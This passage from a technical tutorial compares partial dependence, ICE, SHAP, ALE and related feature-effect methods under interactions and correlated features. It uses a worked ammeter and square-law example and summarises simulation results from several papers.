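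Even with a sensible denominator, the engineer needs to know how large H² would be by chance. Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model and add its shuffled errors to its predictions, which gives an artificial target without interactions. They retrain the full model on this target, recompute H², and repeat the procedure many times. A real interaction should give an H² well above the values from these repetitions. H² still does not show how the interaction changes the curve.

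### Splitting the data into regions

Regional methods divide the rows into groups in which the feature has nearly the same effect, then draw a separate curve for each group. REPID (Herbinger et al., 2022) finds the groups with a decision tree. It first shifts each ICE curve so that its mean is zero, which leaves only differences in shape. It then tries every threshold of every other feature and chooses the split that brings the curves in each group closest to the group's average curve. It repeats this within each group until further splits bring little improvement.

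For the relay, a single split at x2 = 0 gives two regions with the correct curves, 2·x1² and 0. The tree also shows which feature is responsible and its threshold, which the ICE plot does not show.

Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on a random forest trained on 500 rows with six features. The slope of x2 in the true function was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x1 and x3. The average slope was 4, which no row had. REPID split the data first on x3, then split both halves on x1. Together, the splits removed 97.5% of the variation in the shapes of the curves.

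Splitting the data into regions works less well when an interaction changes gradually. For the factory's resistors, a split at x2 = 0 removes 75% of the variation, and four equal regions remove 94%. Even then, the region with x2 between 0.5 and 1 contains parabolas with coefficients from 0.5 to 1. More regions would reduce these differences but give the engineer more plots to read.

REPID's search is also greedy, like the training of a tree. Suppose the function is x1² when x2 and x3 have the same sign and −x1² when they have opposite signs. Splitting on x2 or x3 alone leaves equal numbers of upright and upside-down parabolas in each group, so no first split helps. REPID could therefore stop without splitting, although two levels of splits would separate the curves perfectly.

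REPID builds a separate tree for each feature of interest. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, which can find regions for several features at once and also works with SHAP values. When GADGET is used with SHAP values, the background data for each region should contain only rows from that region. For the relay, this gives SHAP values of 2·(x1² − 1/3) and 0 in the two regions, because x2 no longer changes the effect of the current within either one. With background rows from the whole dataset, the coefficients would stay at 1.5 and 0.5.

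Herbinger and colleagues simulated five independent features, with a different slope for x1 in each of five regions, and trained XGBoost models and random forests on 1,000 rows. They repeated the experiment 30 times, and every version of GADGET found the correct first split each time. On XGBoost models, the versions that used PD or recalculated SHAP values went on to a second level of splits in about 90% of repetitions, but the version that kept the original SHAP values did so in only 10%. Using PD, GADGET typically found the correct number of regions, but the number ranged from 2 to 7 for XGBoost and from 2 to 11 for random forests. An engineer should therefore repeat the search before treating its boundaries as part of the learned function.

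*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between methods to find interactions. It compares PD and SHAP with permutation importance, which measures how much predictions change when random values replace a feature. In an additive model, all three agree once the curves are centred. In a random forest trained on bicycle rentals, the working-day feature ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP, but had no importance by PD. The feature affects when predicted rentals peak, which is at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

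Laberge and colleagues choose regions in which the model is as close to additive as possible. They tested this on 60 random forests and boosted models for six datasets, using only 600 rows from each dataset to find the regions quickly. Their regions reduced the disagreement between methods more than random splits or the regions of an ordinary decision tree fitted to the model's predictions. They also warn that a regional curve can jump where a region boundary cuts through the plotted feature, although the model has no jump there. A break in a regional parabola is therefore not necessarily a fault in the model.

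*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents an interactive tool that takes a single row and narrows the data step by step to rows that resemble it in one feature after another. The tool can show interactions of more than three features, but only for that row, so it is better for investigating one odd prediction than for checking a law across the whole dataset.

### Preventing interactions during training

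The engineer can avoid the problem by training a model in which the current cannot interact with any other feature. Limiting every tree to a single split does this by making the whole model additive. A less restrictive option is an interaction constraint, an XGBoost setting that specifies which features may interact, because it can isolate the current and still let the other features interact with one another. In either case, the ICE curves for the current are parallel, and by Mayer's proof its SHAP and PD plots have the same shape.

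This guarantee applies to the model, not to the real relationship. Trained on plenty of data from the relay, a boosted model of one-split trees would approach the best additive function, which is x1² + 1/3 when x2 is positive and x1² − 1/3 otherwise. Its PD plot for the current would again be the parabola x1², and this time every row would follow its shape. But when the relay selects the bypass, the model would predict −1/3 of a watt at zero current and 2/3 of a watt at 1 ampere, where the true heat is zero in both cases. The additive model misses the entire interaction, which accounts for 31% of the target's variance.

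Friedman and Popescu measured this loss of accuracy in a simulation with 5,000 rows and 100 features, eight of which affected the target. The target contained a three-way interaction, a pairwise interaction and three additive effects. They used rule ensembles, which combine linear terms with rules taken from small trees, and reported error relative to that of always predicting the median.

| Model | Error on noisy test data | Error on the true function |
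|---|---|---|
| Linear terms only | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Two-leaf trees, no interactions | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Larger trees, interactions allowed | 0.49 | 0.18 |

Allowing interactions cut the error by 58% when measured against the true function, but by only about 20% against the noisy test data, because no model can predict the noise. With real measurements, the engineer sees only the error against noisy data, so a modest increase in that error after adding a constraint may mean that the model has lost a large part of the true relationship.

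Leaving out interactions often reduces accuracy only slightly on real data. Bordt and von Luxburg compared an additive model with boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four datasets. The additive model performed fairly well, although on the more complex datasets a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifier relied heavily on interactions but tended to be less accurate than the additive model.

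The engineer can therefore train the model with and without the constraint and compare the test errors over several random splits. If the constrained model does just as well, it is the better one to check, because its curve describes every row. If its error is clearly higher, the current probably interacts with another feature. Sometimes the intended function includes that interaction, as when heat is resistance times current squared. The constraint should then allow current and resistance to interact only with each other, and the engineer should compare the model's joint partial dependence with the whole surface that the law predicts.

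## Correlated features

A training constraint can ensure that one curve describes every row, but it doesn't determine which of several similar features the model uses. If two features rise and fall together, the model can get the same information from either. Partial dependence and interventional SHAP values change one feature without the other, so they evaluate the model on some combinations that never occur. The check's third premise, that the averages cover inputs like the training data, may therefore not hold.

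### Many formulas for one law

Return to the two ammeters in one wire. The current is uniform between −1 and 1 ampere, the readings x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.001 amperes, and the intended function is x1². Now consider the models

f(x1, x2) = a·x1² + (1 − a)·x2².

If x2 equals x1, the two terms add up to x1² for every a. For a between 0 and 1, the small differences between the readings change the prediction by at most 0.002 watts, so the test error can't show which a the model has learned.

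The plots do depend on a. Since x2² averages 1/3, the partial dependence on x1 is a·x1² + (1 − a)/3. The model is additive, so the interventional SHAP value of x1 is a·(x1² − 1/3). Both plots show the full parabola when a = 1, a parabola of 30% of the correct height when a = 0.3, and a flat line when a = 0. All these models compute the square law equally well on the data because x2 is a proxy for x1, meaning it carries the same information. A curve that is too low may therefore only mean that the model computes part of the current from x2.

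A tree model can also use the proxy for only one part of the range. The greedy three-leaf tree for the parabola had thresholds at 0.71 and −0.65 and predicted 0.69, 0.15 and 0.74 watts from left to right. Suppose that differences in the third decimal lead the algorithm to split on x1 at 0.71 and on x2 at −0.65. The predictions for real currents stay practically the same, but each partial dependence plot now shows only one side of the parabola. The partial dependence on x1 is 0.25 watts up to 0.71 amperes and 0.74 watts above that, and the partial dependence on x2 is 0.70 watts up to −0.65 amperes and 0.24 watts above that.

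Adding the SHAP values of the two ammeters gives the parabola again. In a model with only these two features, the SHAP values in each row add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, a property called local accuracy. Here that difference is about x1² − 1/3 for every a. The sum is therefore the right quantity to compare with the law when several features measure the same thing. However, any model that is accurate on the data would give a parabola, so the sum can't show which ammeter the model relies on.

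### A product that looks like a square

The model x1·x2 also fits, because it equals x1² whenever the readings agree. Its PD plot for x1 is flat, because x2 averages zero. The interventional value function is:

| Known features | v | Readings used |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | real pairs |
| x1 | 0 | mostly impossible pairs |
| x2 | 0 | mostly impossible pairs |
| both | x1² | the row itself |

If x1 comes first, it changes v from 1/3 to 0. If it comes second, it changes v from 0 to x1². The SHAP value is the average of the two changes:

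φ1 = 1/2 × [(0 − 1/3) + (x1² − 0)] = (x1² − 1/3)/2.

The SHAP dependence plot therefore shows a parabola at half the proper height, even though the PD plot is flat. If the features were independent, the average SHAP value at each current would equal the partial dependence minus the average prediction, which is −1/3 here.

The parabola also doesn't show how the prediction responds to x1. If x2 stays at 0.5, the prediction is 0.5·x1, a straight line. The curvature appears only because x2 changes with x1 from row to row. From this SHAP plot, an engineer could not distinguish the product from (x1² + x2²)/2, because both give the same half-height parabola. ICE curves would distinguish them, because the curves are straight lines for the product and parabolas for the average of the squares. The difference matters if the second ammeter fails and reads zero, because the average of the squares then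 predicts half the heat and the product predicts none.

### Predictions where there were no data

Unlike a formula, a tree ensemble has to extrapolate to pairs of readings that are missing from its training data. For readings of −1 and 0.9, the three-leaf tree that splits on both ammeters predicts 0.15 watts, the value it learned for weak currents, although both readings are strong. Training did not correct this prediction because no training row contains such a pair.

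*Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that PD plots, ICE curves and permutation importance are misleading for flexible models with correlated features, because all three put considerable weight on predictions in regions with no data. In a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status, for example, they would evaluate predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

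Hooker and Mentch's first simulation uses ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a target that is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. Five features have a weight of 1, and the other weights are 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Two of the features with weight 1 have a correlation with each other of either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 rows, 50 times each. Without correlation, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for all three types of model. With a correlation of 0.9, it ranked the correlated pair above the other features of weight 1 for the forests and networks, and often above the feature of weight 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for the linear regressions. The slope of a linear model's partial dependence curve equals the fitted coefficient however strongly the features correlate, so correlation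 causes errors only when the model is flexible.

A smaller simulation by Hooker and Mentch shows how the errors arise in trees. The target was x1 plus noise, and x2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They trained a forest on 200 rows and repeated this 100 times. The forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x1 where there were data, but they also depended on x2 in the regions without data, where one feature was high and the other low.

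A leaf that covers an empty corner must also extend to some training rows. It extends along x1 in some trees and along x2 in others, so the forest's prediction there mixes averages from opposite ends of the data, and almost any training row can contribute. The ICE curves therefore followed the true line fairly well over the range of x1 that the data supported for each row, but departed from it elsewhere.

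Drawing only the supported part of each ICE curve shows this, but Hooker and Mentch warn against averaging those parts into a single curve. That curve would attribute the effects of x2 to x1, as the conditional average does.

Under the narrower condition given in *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024), regions with few data affect the partial dependence on a feature only if that feature both interacts and correlates with others. The condition applies to interactions in the learned function, which may include some that the real relationship lacks. The three-leaf tree, for instance, contains an interaction even though the square law needs only one feature.

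Friedman also proposes a test for models written as sums of products, which compares partial dependence with a "partial association" function. Partial dependence multiplies each function of x1 by the overall average of the factor that contains the other features. Partial association multiplies it by that factor's average given the function of x1. For x1·x2, partial dependence gives x1 × 0 = 0 and partial association gives x1 × x1 = x1². A difference this large means that the correlation affects the curve. For a·x1² + (1 − a)·x2², both give a·x1² up to a constant, so the test doesn't detect a proxy that enters additively.

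### Accumulated local effects

Apley developed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid most of this extrapolation. An ALE curve adds up small changes in the prediction and measures each change only on rows near the feature value in question. For a smooth function,

ALE(x1) = ∫ from the lowest value to x1 of E[ slope of f in x1 | x1 = z ] dz − constant.

Tree models have no useful slopes, so the practical calculation uses differences:

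1. Divide the range of x1 into intervals, usually with equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, predict once with x1 at the upper edge and once with x1 at the lower edge. Keep the other features at the row's own values, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

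With four intervals, the first four steps give these results for two of the functions that fit the ammeter data:

| Interval of x1 | Average change, x1² | Running total | Average change, x1·x2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| −0.5 to 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |

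The running totals for x1² follow the full parabola, and those for x1·x2 follow the same parabola scaled by one half. Integrating the average slope gives the same result for x1·x2. Its slope in x1 is x2, which averages z in rows where x1 = z. The integral of z from −1 to x1 is (x1² − 1)/2, and centring it gives (x1² − 1/3)/2, the same curve as the interventional SHAP values.

ALE returns the correct curve for any additive function, however strongly the features correlate. Partial dependence does too, but ALE relies much less on predictions for unusual combinations of feature values. ALE also avoids the bias of the conditional average, because step 2 compares two predictions with the same x2, so the x2 term in x1² + x2 cancels.

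Apley demonstrates the advantage of accumulated local effects (ALE) plots over partial dependence (PD) plots with a 100-leaf tree trained on 200 rows in which x2 nearly equals x1. The target is x1 + x2², without noise. At low values, the PD curve for x1 is much too high and the one for x2 is too low, because both average over predictions for combinations of x1 and x2 that don't occur in the training data. The ALE curves stay close to the true line and parabola. ALE also takes less computation, with two predictions per row for the whole curve, while a PD plot with 50 grid points needs 50 per row.

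ALE doesn't solve the proxy problem. The table lists what each method shows for x1 when the two readings are practically equal. Every curve is shifted to average zero, and q stands for x1² − 1/3.

| Learned function | PD | ALE | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1² | q | q | q | q/2 |
| a·x1² + (1 − a)·x2² | a·q | a·q | a·q | q/2 |
| x2² | 0 | 0 | 0 | q/2 |
| x1·x2 | 0 | q/2 | q/2 | q/2 |

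When the two ammeters' readings are this close, even ALE extrapolates a little. If the intervals are 0.02 amperes wide, moving one reading to the edge of its interval can separate it from the other reading by up to 0.02 amperes, which is 20 times the largest difference in the data. For the three-leaf tree that splits on both ammeters, the ALE curve for x1 has a single step at 0.71 amperes and, like the PD plot, misses the left side of the valley.

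Interactions remain a problem even at moderate correlations. If x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation ρ, the PD curve of x1·x2 is flat, while the ALE curve is ρ·(x1² − 1)/2. (The paper prints twice this, but its own definition gives the smaller value.) Apley considers it unclear whether either curve is meaningful when correlated features interact strongly, and recommends looking at the interaction itself. A shallow parabola in an ALE plot can therefore come from an interaction, so engineers should check the ICE curves before concluding that the model squares the feature.

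In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose restricted designs for ALE plots and two importance measures that reduce or eliminate extrapolation to unrealistic inputs.

### Two value functions for two questions

Conditional SHAP values avoid impossible pairs of feature values, but they produce the same curve for all four functions in the table above (last column), including the one that never uses x1. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether this is a fault.

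Janzing and colleagues regard it as a flaw that conditional SHAP values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into the model. However the real features affect one another, the entered numbers cause the output, so anyone studying the model can change one and leave the others alone. In their example, the model is f = x1, and x1 and x2 are always both 0 or both 1. The unused x2 gets a conditional SHAP value of −0.25 or 0.25, although changing it never changes the output.

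They also ran experiments with linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Interventional SHAP values came closer to this than conditional ones. But for a linear model, the interventional definition gives that same product, so the experiments cannot show which definition is right.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional SHAP values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Their strongest example uses 10,000 simulated rows with 20 features. In 99% of rows, all the features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree ensemble that detects unusual rows, identified all the outliers. The first five features should have the five largest SHAP values for these rows, since only they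 break the pattern. Interventional values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often.

The interventional errors arose because mixing features from different rows created new outliers. The forest reacts to such mixtures, so the SHAP values describe the forest's behavior correctly, but they don't explain why a particular row is unusual.

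Frye and colleagues also show how interventional values can hide bias. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its direct dependence on sex. The new model made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the overall interventional value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both models, because they depend only on how a model behaves on realistic inputs. Conditional values are therefore useful when auditing for discrimination, where proxies should count, but not for an engineer who wants to distinguish models that agree on the data.

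Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational SHAP values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. They then set the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much further with the interventional rankings, so these would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

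For the opposite case, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional rankings recovered more of the 40 genes because they also assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

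By this standard, a check of the learned function should use interventional values. Their weakness is that they depend on the model's predictions for inputs unlike those in the data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model and the true function can agree everywhere on the data and still have drastically different SHAP values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both interventional and conditional values, including that conditional values need an additional model of how the features depend on one another.

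*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) suggests checking conditional SHAP values by training an additive model on the same data. If the additive model is as accurate as the original, the values can generally be trusted. In the ammeter example, however, the additive model x1² is as accurate as x1·x2, so the values pass the test even though they cannot show which of the two the original model computes.

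Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or interventional Shapley values when features are correlated. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed and proposes a way to keep interventional averaging without extrapolation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) warns that interventional values inflate the importance of correlated features. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every report of SHAP values name the value function, which at least lets readers see what the values measure.

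### First-mover bias in boosting

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that boosting tends to favour whichever feature it uses first. The splits may therefore be divided unevenly between the two ammeters, even though both are available at every split. If the first tree splits on x1, it removes part of the signal that x1 and x2 share, but in their account x1 still fits the errors left for later trees slightly better than x2 does. This small advantage accumulates over thousands of trees, and another random seed could give it to x2 instead.

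The simulated data had 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five, and the target was a weighted sum of the group averages. The models were retrained 50 times, each time on newly drawn data. The stability score is the average rank correlation between the SHAP importance rankings from different runs, so identical rankings would score 1.

| Method | Stability, correlation 0 | Stability, correlation 0.9 |
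|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 |
| SHAP values averaged over models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| SHAP values averaged over deliberately varied models | 0.973 | 0.977 |

The very large model was the least stable, and averaging over independently trained models removed the effect of correlation. But the large model was also less stable when the features were uncorrelated, and its prediction error was clearly higher at both levels of correlation, so first-mover bias can't explain the whole gap. A more direct experiment varied only the number of trees. As a single model grew, its importance became more concentrated on one feature within a correlated group, but this didn't happen when the same number of trees was divided among independent models.

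These scores measure how features rank by average absolute SHAP value, not the shapes of their curves. Two models could rank all the features identically even if one has a parabola where the other has a V. For the two ammeters, the mechanism would push *a* towards 0 or 1, and retraining could turn the curve for x1 from a full parabola into a nearly flat line.

Averaging the SHAP values of many models would give a more repeatable curve, probably near half height, but it might not describe the particular model in use. If the SHAP values are all computed with the same background rows, the averaged curve describes a combined model that averages the individual models' predictions. An engineer who wants to rely on the averaged plot should therefore deploy the combined model.

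### A decomposition for dependent features

The previous section used partial dependence to separate main effects from interactions, so that decomposition also relies on extrapolation when features are correlated. The Hoeffding decomposition avoids this by defining the main effects and interactions over the real distribution of the data. At every value of x1, the interaction f12 must average to zero over the values of x2 that occur with it, and likewise with the features swapped. Anything that a main effect can express therefore goes into the main effect.

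*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) shows how to estimate these parts for tree ensembles. For each tree, TreeHFD divides the inputs into a grid using the tree's thresholds on each feature. It represents every main effect and interaction as a function that is constant within each cell. A least-squares fit then chooses the constants so that the parts add up to the tree's predictions on the data and meet the zero-average conditions as closely as possible. The ensemble's decomposition is the sum of the results for all trees. Like interventional SHAP, the method attributes nothing to a feature that the model never uses.

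Bénard tested it on six normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The target was sin(2π·x1) + x1·x2 + x3·x4 plus noise. The model was XGBoost with 100 trees, trained on 5,000 rows. The table gives the mean squared error of three estimated parts against the exact formulas. The TreeSHAP values come from XGBoost's own routine, which uses the path-dependent version.

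| Part | TreeHFD against Hoeffding | TreeSHAP against Hoeffding | TreeSHAP against interventional | TreeSHAP against conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Main effect of x2 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Interaction of x1 and x2 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

TreeHFD estimated the Hoeffding decomposition more accurately than TreeSHAP did, as expected, since TreeSHAP isn't designed to estimate it. More surprisingly, TreeSHAP's values were mostly closer to that decomposition than to either SHAP definition.

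On nine real datasets, TreeHFD with pairwise interactions reproduced the XGBoost predictions with an error of at most 3% of their variance. It also separated main effects from interactions better than TreeSHAP did. In the datasets for which Bénard reports it, the largest correlation between an interaction and one of its own main effects was at most 0.07 with TreeHFD and 0.13 to 0.9 with TreeSHAP. On California house prices, TreeHFD's curve for longitude showed a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which was barely visible with TreeSHAP.

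A Hoeffding main effect is not the response to changing one feature alone. For the x1·x2 term in the simulation, the zero-average conditions give x2 a main effect of 0.4·(x2² − 1), although the term is linear in x2 when x1 is fixed. ALE gives 0.25·(x2² − 1) for the same term, and partial dependence gives a flat line. All three are correct by their own definitions, so an analyst has to specify which one they are comparing with an expected parabola.

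TreeHFD is also limited for the ammeters because its theory requires every combination of values to have some chance of occurring. Two nearly identical readings don't meet that condition, so the data cannot determine how much of the parabola belongs to each. If the wiring shows that both instruments measure the same current, the engineer can remove x2 and retrain, which is one of the alternatives Hooker and Mentch recommend for measuring importance. If the test error stays the same, the second reading added no useful information, and the curve for x1 in the new model should show the whole parabola.

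## Whether the model's curve matches the true relationship

Even if removing the second ammeter restores the whole parabola, another training set might have given a different curve, and a law other than a square law might have given one that looks just as good. The check's fourth premise concerns both possibilities.

### Two questions about one curve

A PD curve shows how a model's predictions change with the current, and people also read it as evidence of how the heat in the circuit changes. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) calls the first use model audit and the second scientific inference. An auditor already knows what the model should do and looks for departures, while a scientist trusts the model and wants to learn from it. The paper attributes much of the controversy over interpretation methods to confusing the two,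 and it advises scientists to rely on a model only after several rounds of auditing.

An engineer who already knows the square law is auditing the model and needs a curve that accurately describes that model. If the square law is only a hypothesis and the plot is meant as evidence for it, the curve must also be close to the one the true relationship would give. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data*, define that second curve as the partial dependence of the true function, which gives the average outcome for every combination of feature values.

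Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, work out how far an estimated curve is likely to be from this target. At any value of x1, the expected squared error is

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

The expectation covers all the training sets and background samples that the engineer might have drawn.

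| Part | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | the average curve of many retrained models differs from the true one | another kind of model, or data from regions that had none |
| Estimation bias | computing the curve from a sample shifts it in a consistent direction | for PD, background rows that the model was not trained on; for ALE, also narrow intervals with no empty ones |
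| Model variance | a new training set gives a different curve | more training rows, or averaging several models |
| Estimation variance | new background rows give a different curve for the same model | more background rows |

For PD, the model bias at a given x1 is the typical prediction minus the true value, averaged over all values of the other features. That includes values that never occur together with this x1. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in the average, so the curve can be right where individual predictions are wrong.

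At a given feature value, the estimation variance of partial dependence (PD) is the variance of the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves divided by the number of background rows. After the curves are centred, only interactions contribute to this variance. Heiß and colleagues confirmed this by computing PD on the true functions rather than a fitted model. The error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of rows for a feature with interactions, and was negligible at every sample size for a feature without them.

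### An experiment with known functions

Heiß and colleagues then measured the errors of trained models on data from three functions:

| True function | Features |
|---|---|
| x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2 | standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2 |
| 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5 | independent, uniform between 0 and 1 |
| √(x1² + x2² + 2·x1·x2·cos(θ1 − θ2)) | independent amplitudes and phases of two interfering waves |

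Each dataset also had two irrelevant features and noise. The models were XGBoost and a spline model, which adds up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs of features. Heiß and colleagues trained two versions of each model, one tuned and one set to overfit. They used datasets of 1,250 and 10,000 rows and repeated each experiment 30 times with new data.

Each curve was computed in three ways. The first used the same rows for training and for the curve. The second trained the model on 80% of the rows and computed the curve on the other 20%, the validation rows. The third, five-fold cross-validation, trained five models, each on four fifths of the rows, computed each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averaged the five curves.

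In the function with correlated features, both features average zero, so the interaction drops out of the PD curves. The true PD curve is a straight line for x1 and the parabola x2²/2 for x2. The table gives the mean squared errors of the tuned models, computed on validation rows after centring.

| Feature | Rows | XGBoost, PD | XGBoost, ALE | Spline model, PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1,250 | 0.301 | 0.047 | 0.009 |
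| x1 | 10,000 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| x2 | 1,250 | 0.167 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| x2 | 10,000 | 0.123 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The parabola x2²/2 has a variance of 0.5 over the data. XGBoost's partial dependence error for x2 is a third of that variance with 1,250 rows and still a quarter with 10,000. Nearly all of the error is bias. For x1 with 10,000 rows, for example, squared bias accounts for 0.176 of the total error of 0.180.

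Training on eight times as many rows did not remove the bias because the new rows made the same diagonal strip denser but hardly widened it. Among rows with x1 = 2, about 95% have x2 between 0.9 and 2.7. The partial dependence at x1 = 2 averages over every value of x2 in the data, and only 17% of those lie in that interval. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, for example, the true value is 2, but almost no training rows are near this point. The leaf that covers it may contain rows from around (2, 1.8), where the function is 7.2, or from around (0, 0), where it is 0.

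The spline model made much smaller errors despite having the same gaps in its data. Its smooth surface for the pair probably continued in the right direction into those gaps, which is easier when the true function is a simple polynomial.

ALE also did far better than PD with XGBoost. With 1,250 rows of data, the errors for x1 on the training rows were 0.28 for PD and 0.016 for ALE. But Heiß and colleagues compared each method's estimate with that method's own true curve. The true ALE curve for x2 is 0.95·x2² up to a constant, because ALE includes part of the interaction when features are correlated. An engineer who expected x2²/2 would see a parabola almost twice as steep, even though the ALE estimate was accurate.

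With independent features, partial dependence (PD) recovered a quadratic well. The term 20·(x3 − 0.5)² has a variance of 2.2. Tuned XGBoost's PD error for this term fell from 0.051 (2.3% of the variance) with 1,250 rows to 0.007 (0.3%) with 10,000. Accumulated local effects (ALE) were less accurate, with errors of 0.131 and 0.011. PD was also more accurate than ALE for the wave amplitude x1.

A model that predicts better does not always have a partial dependence (PD) curve closer to the true relationship. With correlated features and 10,000 rows, the overfitted XGBoost model predicted new rows less accurately than the tuned one but had a smaller PD error for x1 (0.103 against 0.180). For x2, the overfitted model had the larger error (0.270 against 0.123).

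The choice of rows had little effect on the bias of PD, even for overfitted models, but it had more effect on the variance. For the overfitted XGBoost with 1,250 rows, the variance of the PD curve for x2 was 0.226 on training rows, 0.242 on validation rows and 0.129 with cross-validation. Small validation sets affected ALE more, because 250 rows spread over about 100 intervals leave two or three in each. Heiß and colleagues conclude that using the training rows is safe in practice, and that cross-validation is a good alternative for models that may overfit. The drawback of cross-validation for an audit is that its curve averages five models, and the model the engineer deploys may not be one of them.

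### Confidence bands

Many PD plots have a shaded band around the curve. The simplest kind shows how much the same model's curve would change with different background rows. Adding background rows makes this band as narrow as the engineer likes, even if the model is badly wrong.

A band that excludes the variance from retraining the model leaves out most of the variation. For x1 in the sine function, Heiß and colleagues found that the tuned XGBoost's PD curve had a variance of 0.0217 on the training rows, and retraining accounted for 0.0209 of it. A band based on the remainder would be about a fifth as wide as one based on the full variance.

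Molnar and colleagues therefore retrain the model m times on different parts of the data and average the m curves. They estimate the variance of the average curve as

(1/m + c) × (variance among the m curves),

where c is the number of rows left out of each training set divided by the number in it. If every model had its own fresh data, c would be 0. With a single dataset, the models share many training rows, so their curves resemble one another too closely, and c corrects for this. With 15 models, each trained on 63% of the rows, c is 0.58 and the corrected band is about three times as wide as the uncorrected one.

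Molnar and colleagues tested these bands on two simulated functions with linear models, single trees and random forests. A 95% band should contain its target 95% of the time. Across 10,000 repetitions, the uncorrected bands contained it only 33% to 59% of the time, and the corrected bands 80% to 98%. For random forests, the uncorrected range was 35% to 39% and the corrected range 83% to 87%. Retraining many more times made the coverage worse, because extra models narrow the band without adding data. Molnar and colleagues recommend retraining about 15 times.

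The target in this test was the average curve that the training method would give over many datasets. That curve differs from the true one by the model's bias, which retraining cannot reveal. In the experiment with correlated features and 10,000 rows, XGBoost's PD curve for x2 had a standard deviation of about 0.07 across datasets, but its typical bias was 0.34. A correct 95% band would extend about 0.13 to either side of the average curve and would miss the true parabola over much of the range.

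Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting such a band as a statement about the world requires assuming that the training method is unbiased, which nobody can test. Their example uses a neural network to relate students' mathematics grades to their Portuguese grades. The band for one fixed model was narrow. When they included retraining, it became wide for Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17 out of 20, where data were sparse, and stayed fairly narrow in between.

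*Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values* (Cook, Gupton and colleagues, 2021) builds bands by retraining the model on many bootstrap samples and computing a PD curve each time. At each value of the feature, the band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the curves.

Cook and colleagues tested boosted trees on 3,000 rows generated from a linear function with slopes of 1, −2 and 10 for three features. The PD curves had average slopes of 0.62, −1.55 and 8.68. All three are shallower than the true slopes, which Cook and colleagues attribute to the curves flattening at the edges of the data. The standard error of the first slope was 0.28, so an interval of two standard errors on either side includes the true value of 1, but it is wide enough to include 0.1 as well.

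In another simulation, the target contained the term 10·x1². The boosted trees learned it without a squared column in the data, and Cook and colleagues describe the PD curve for x1 as "distinctly quadratic". They judged this from the plot, without comparing the curve with other shapes.

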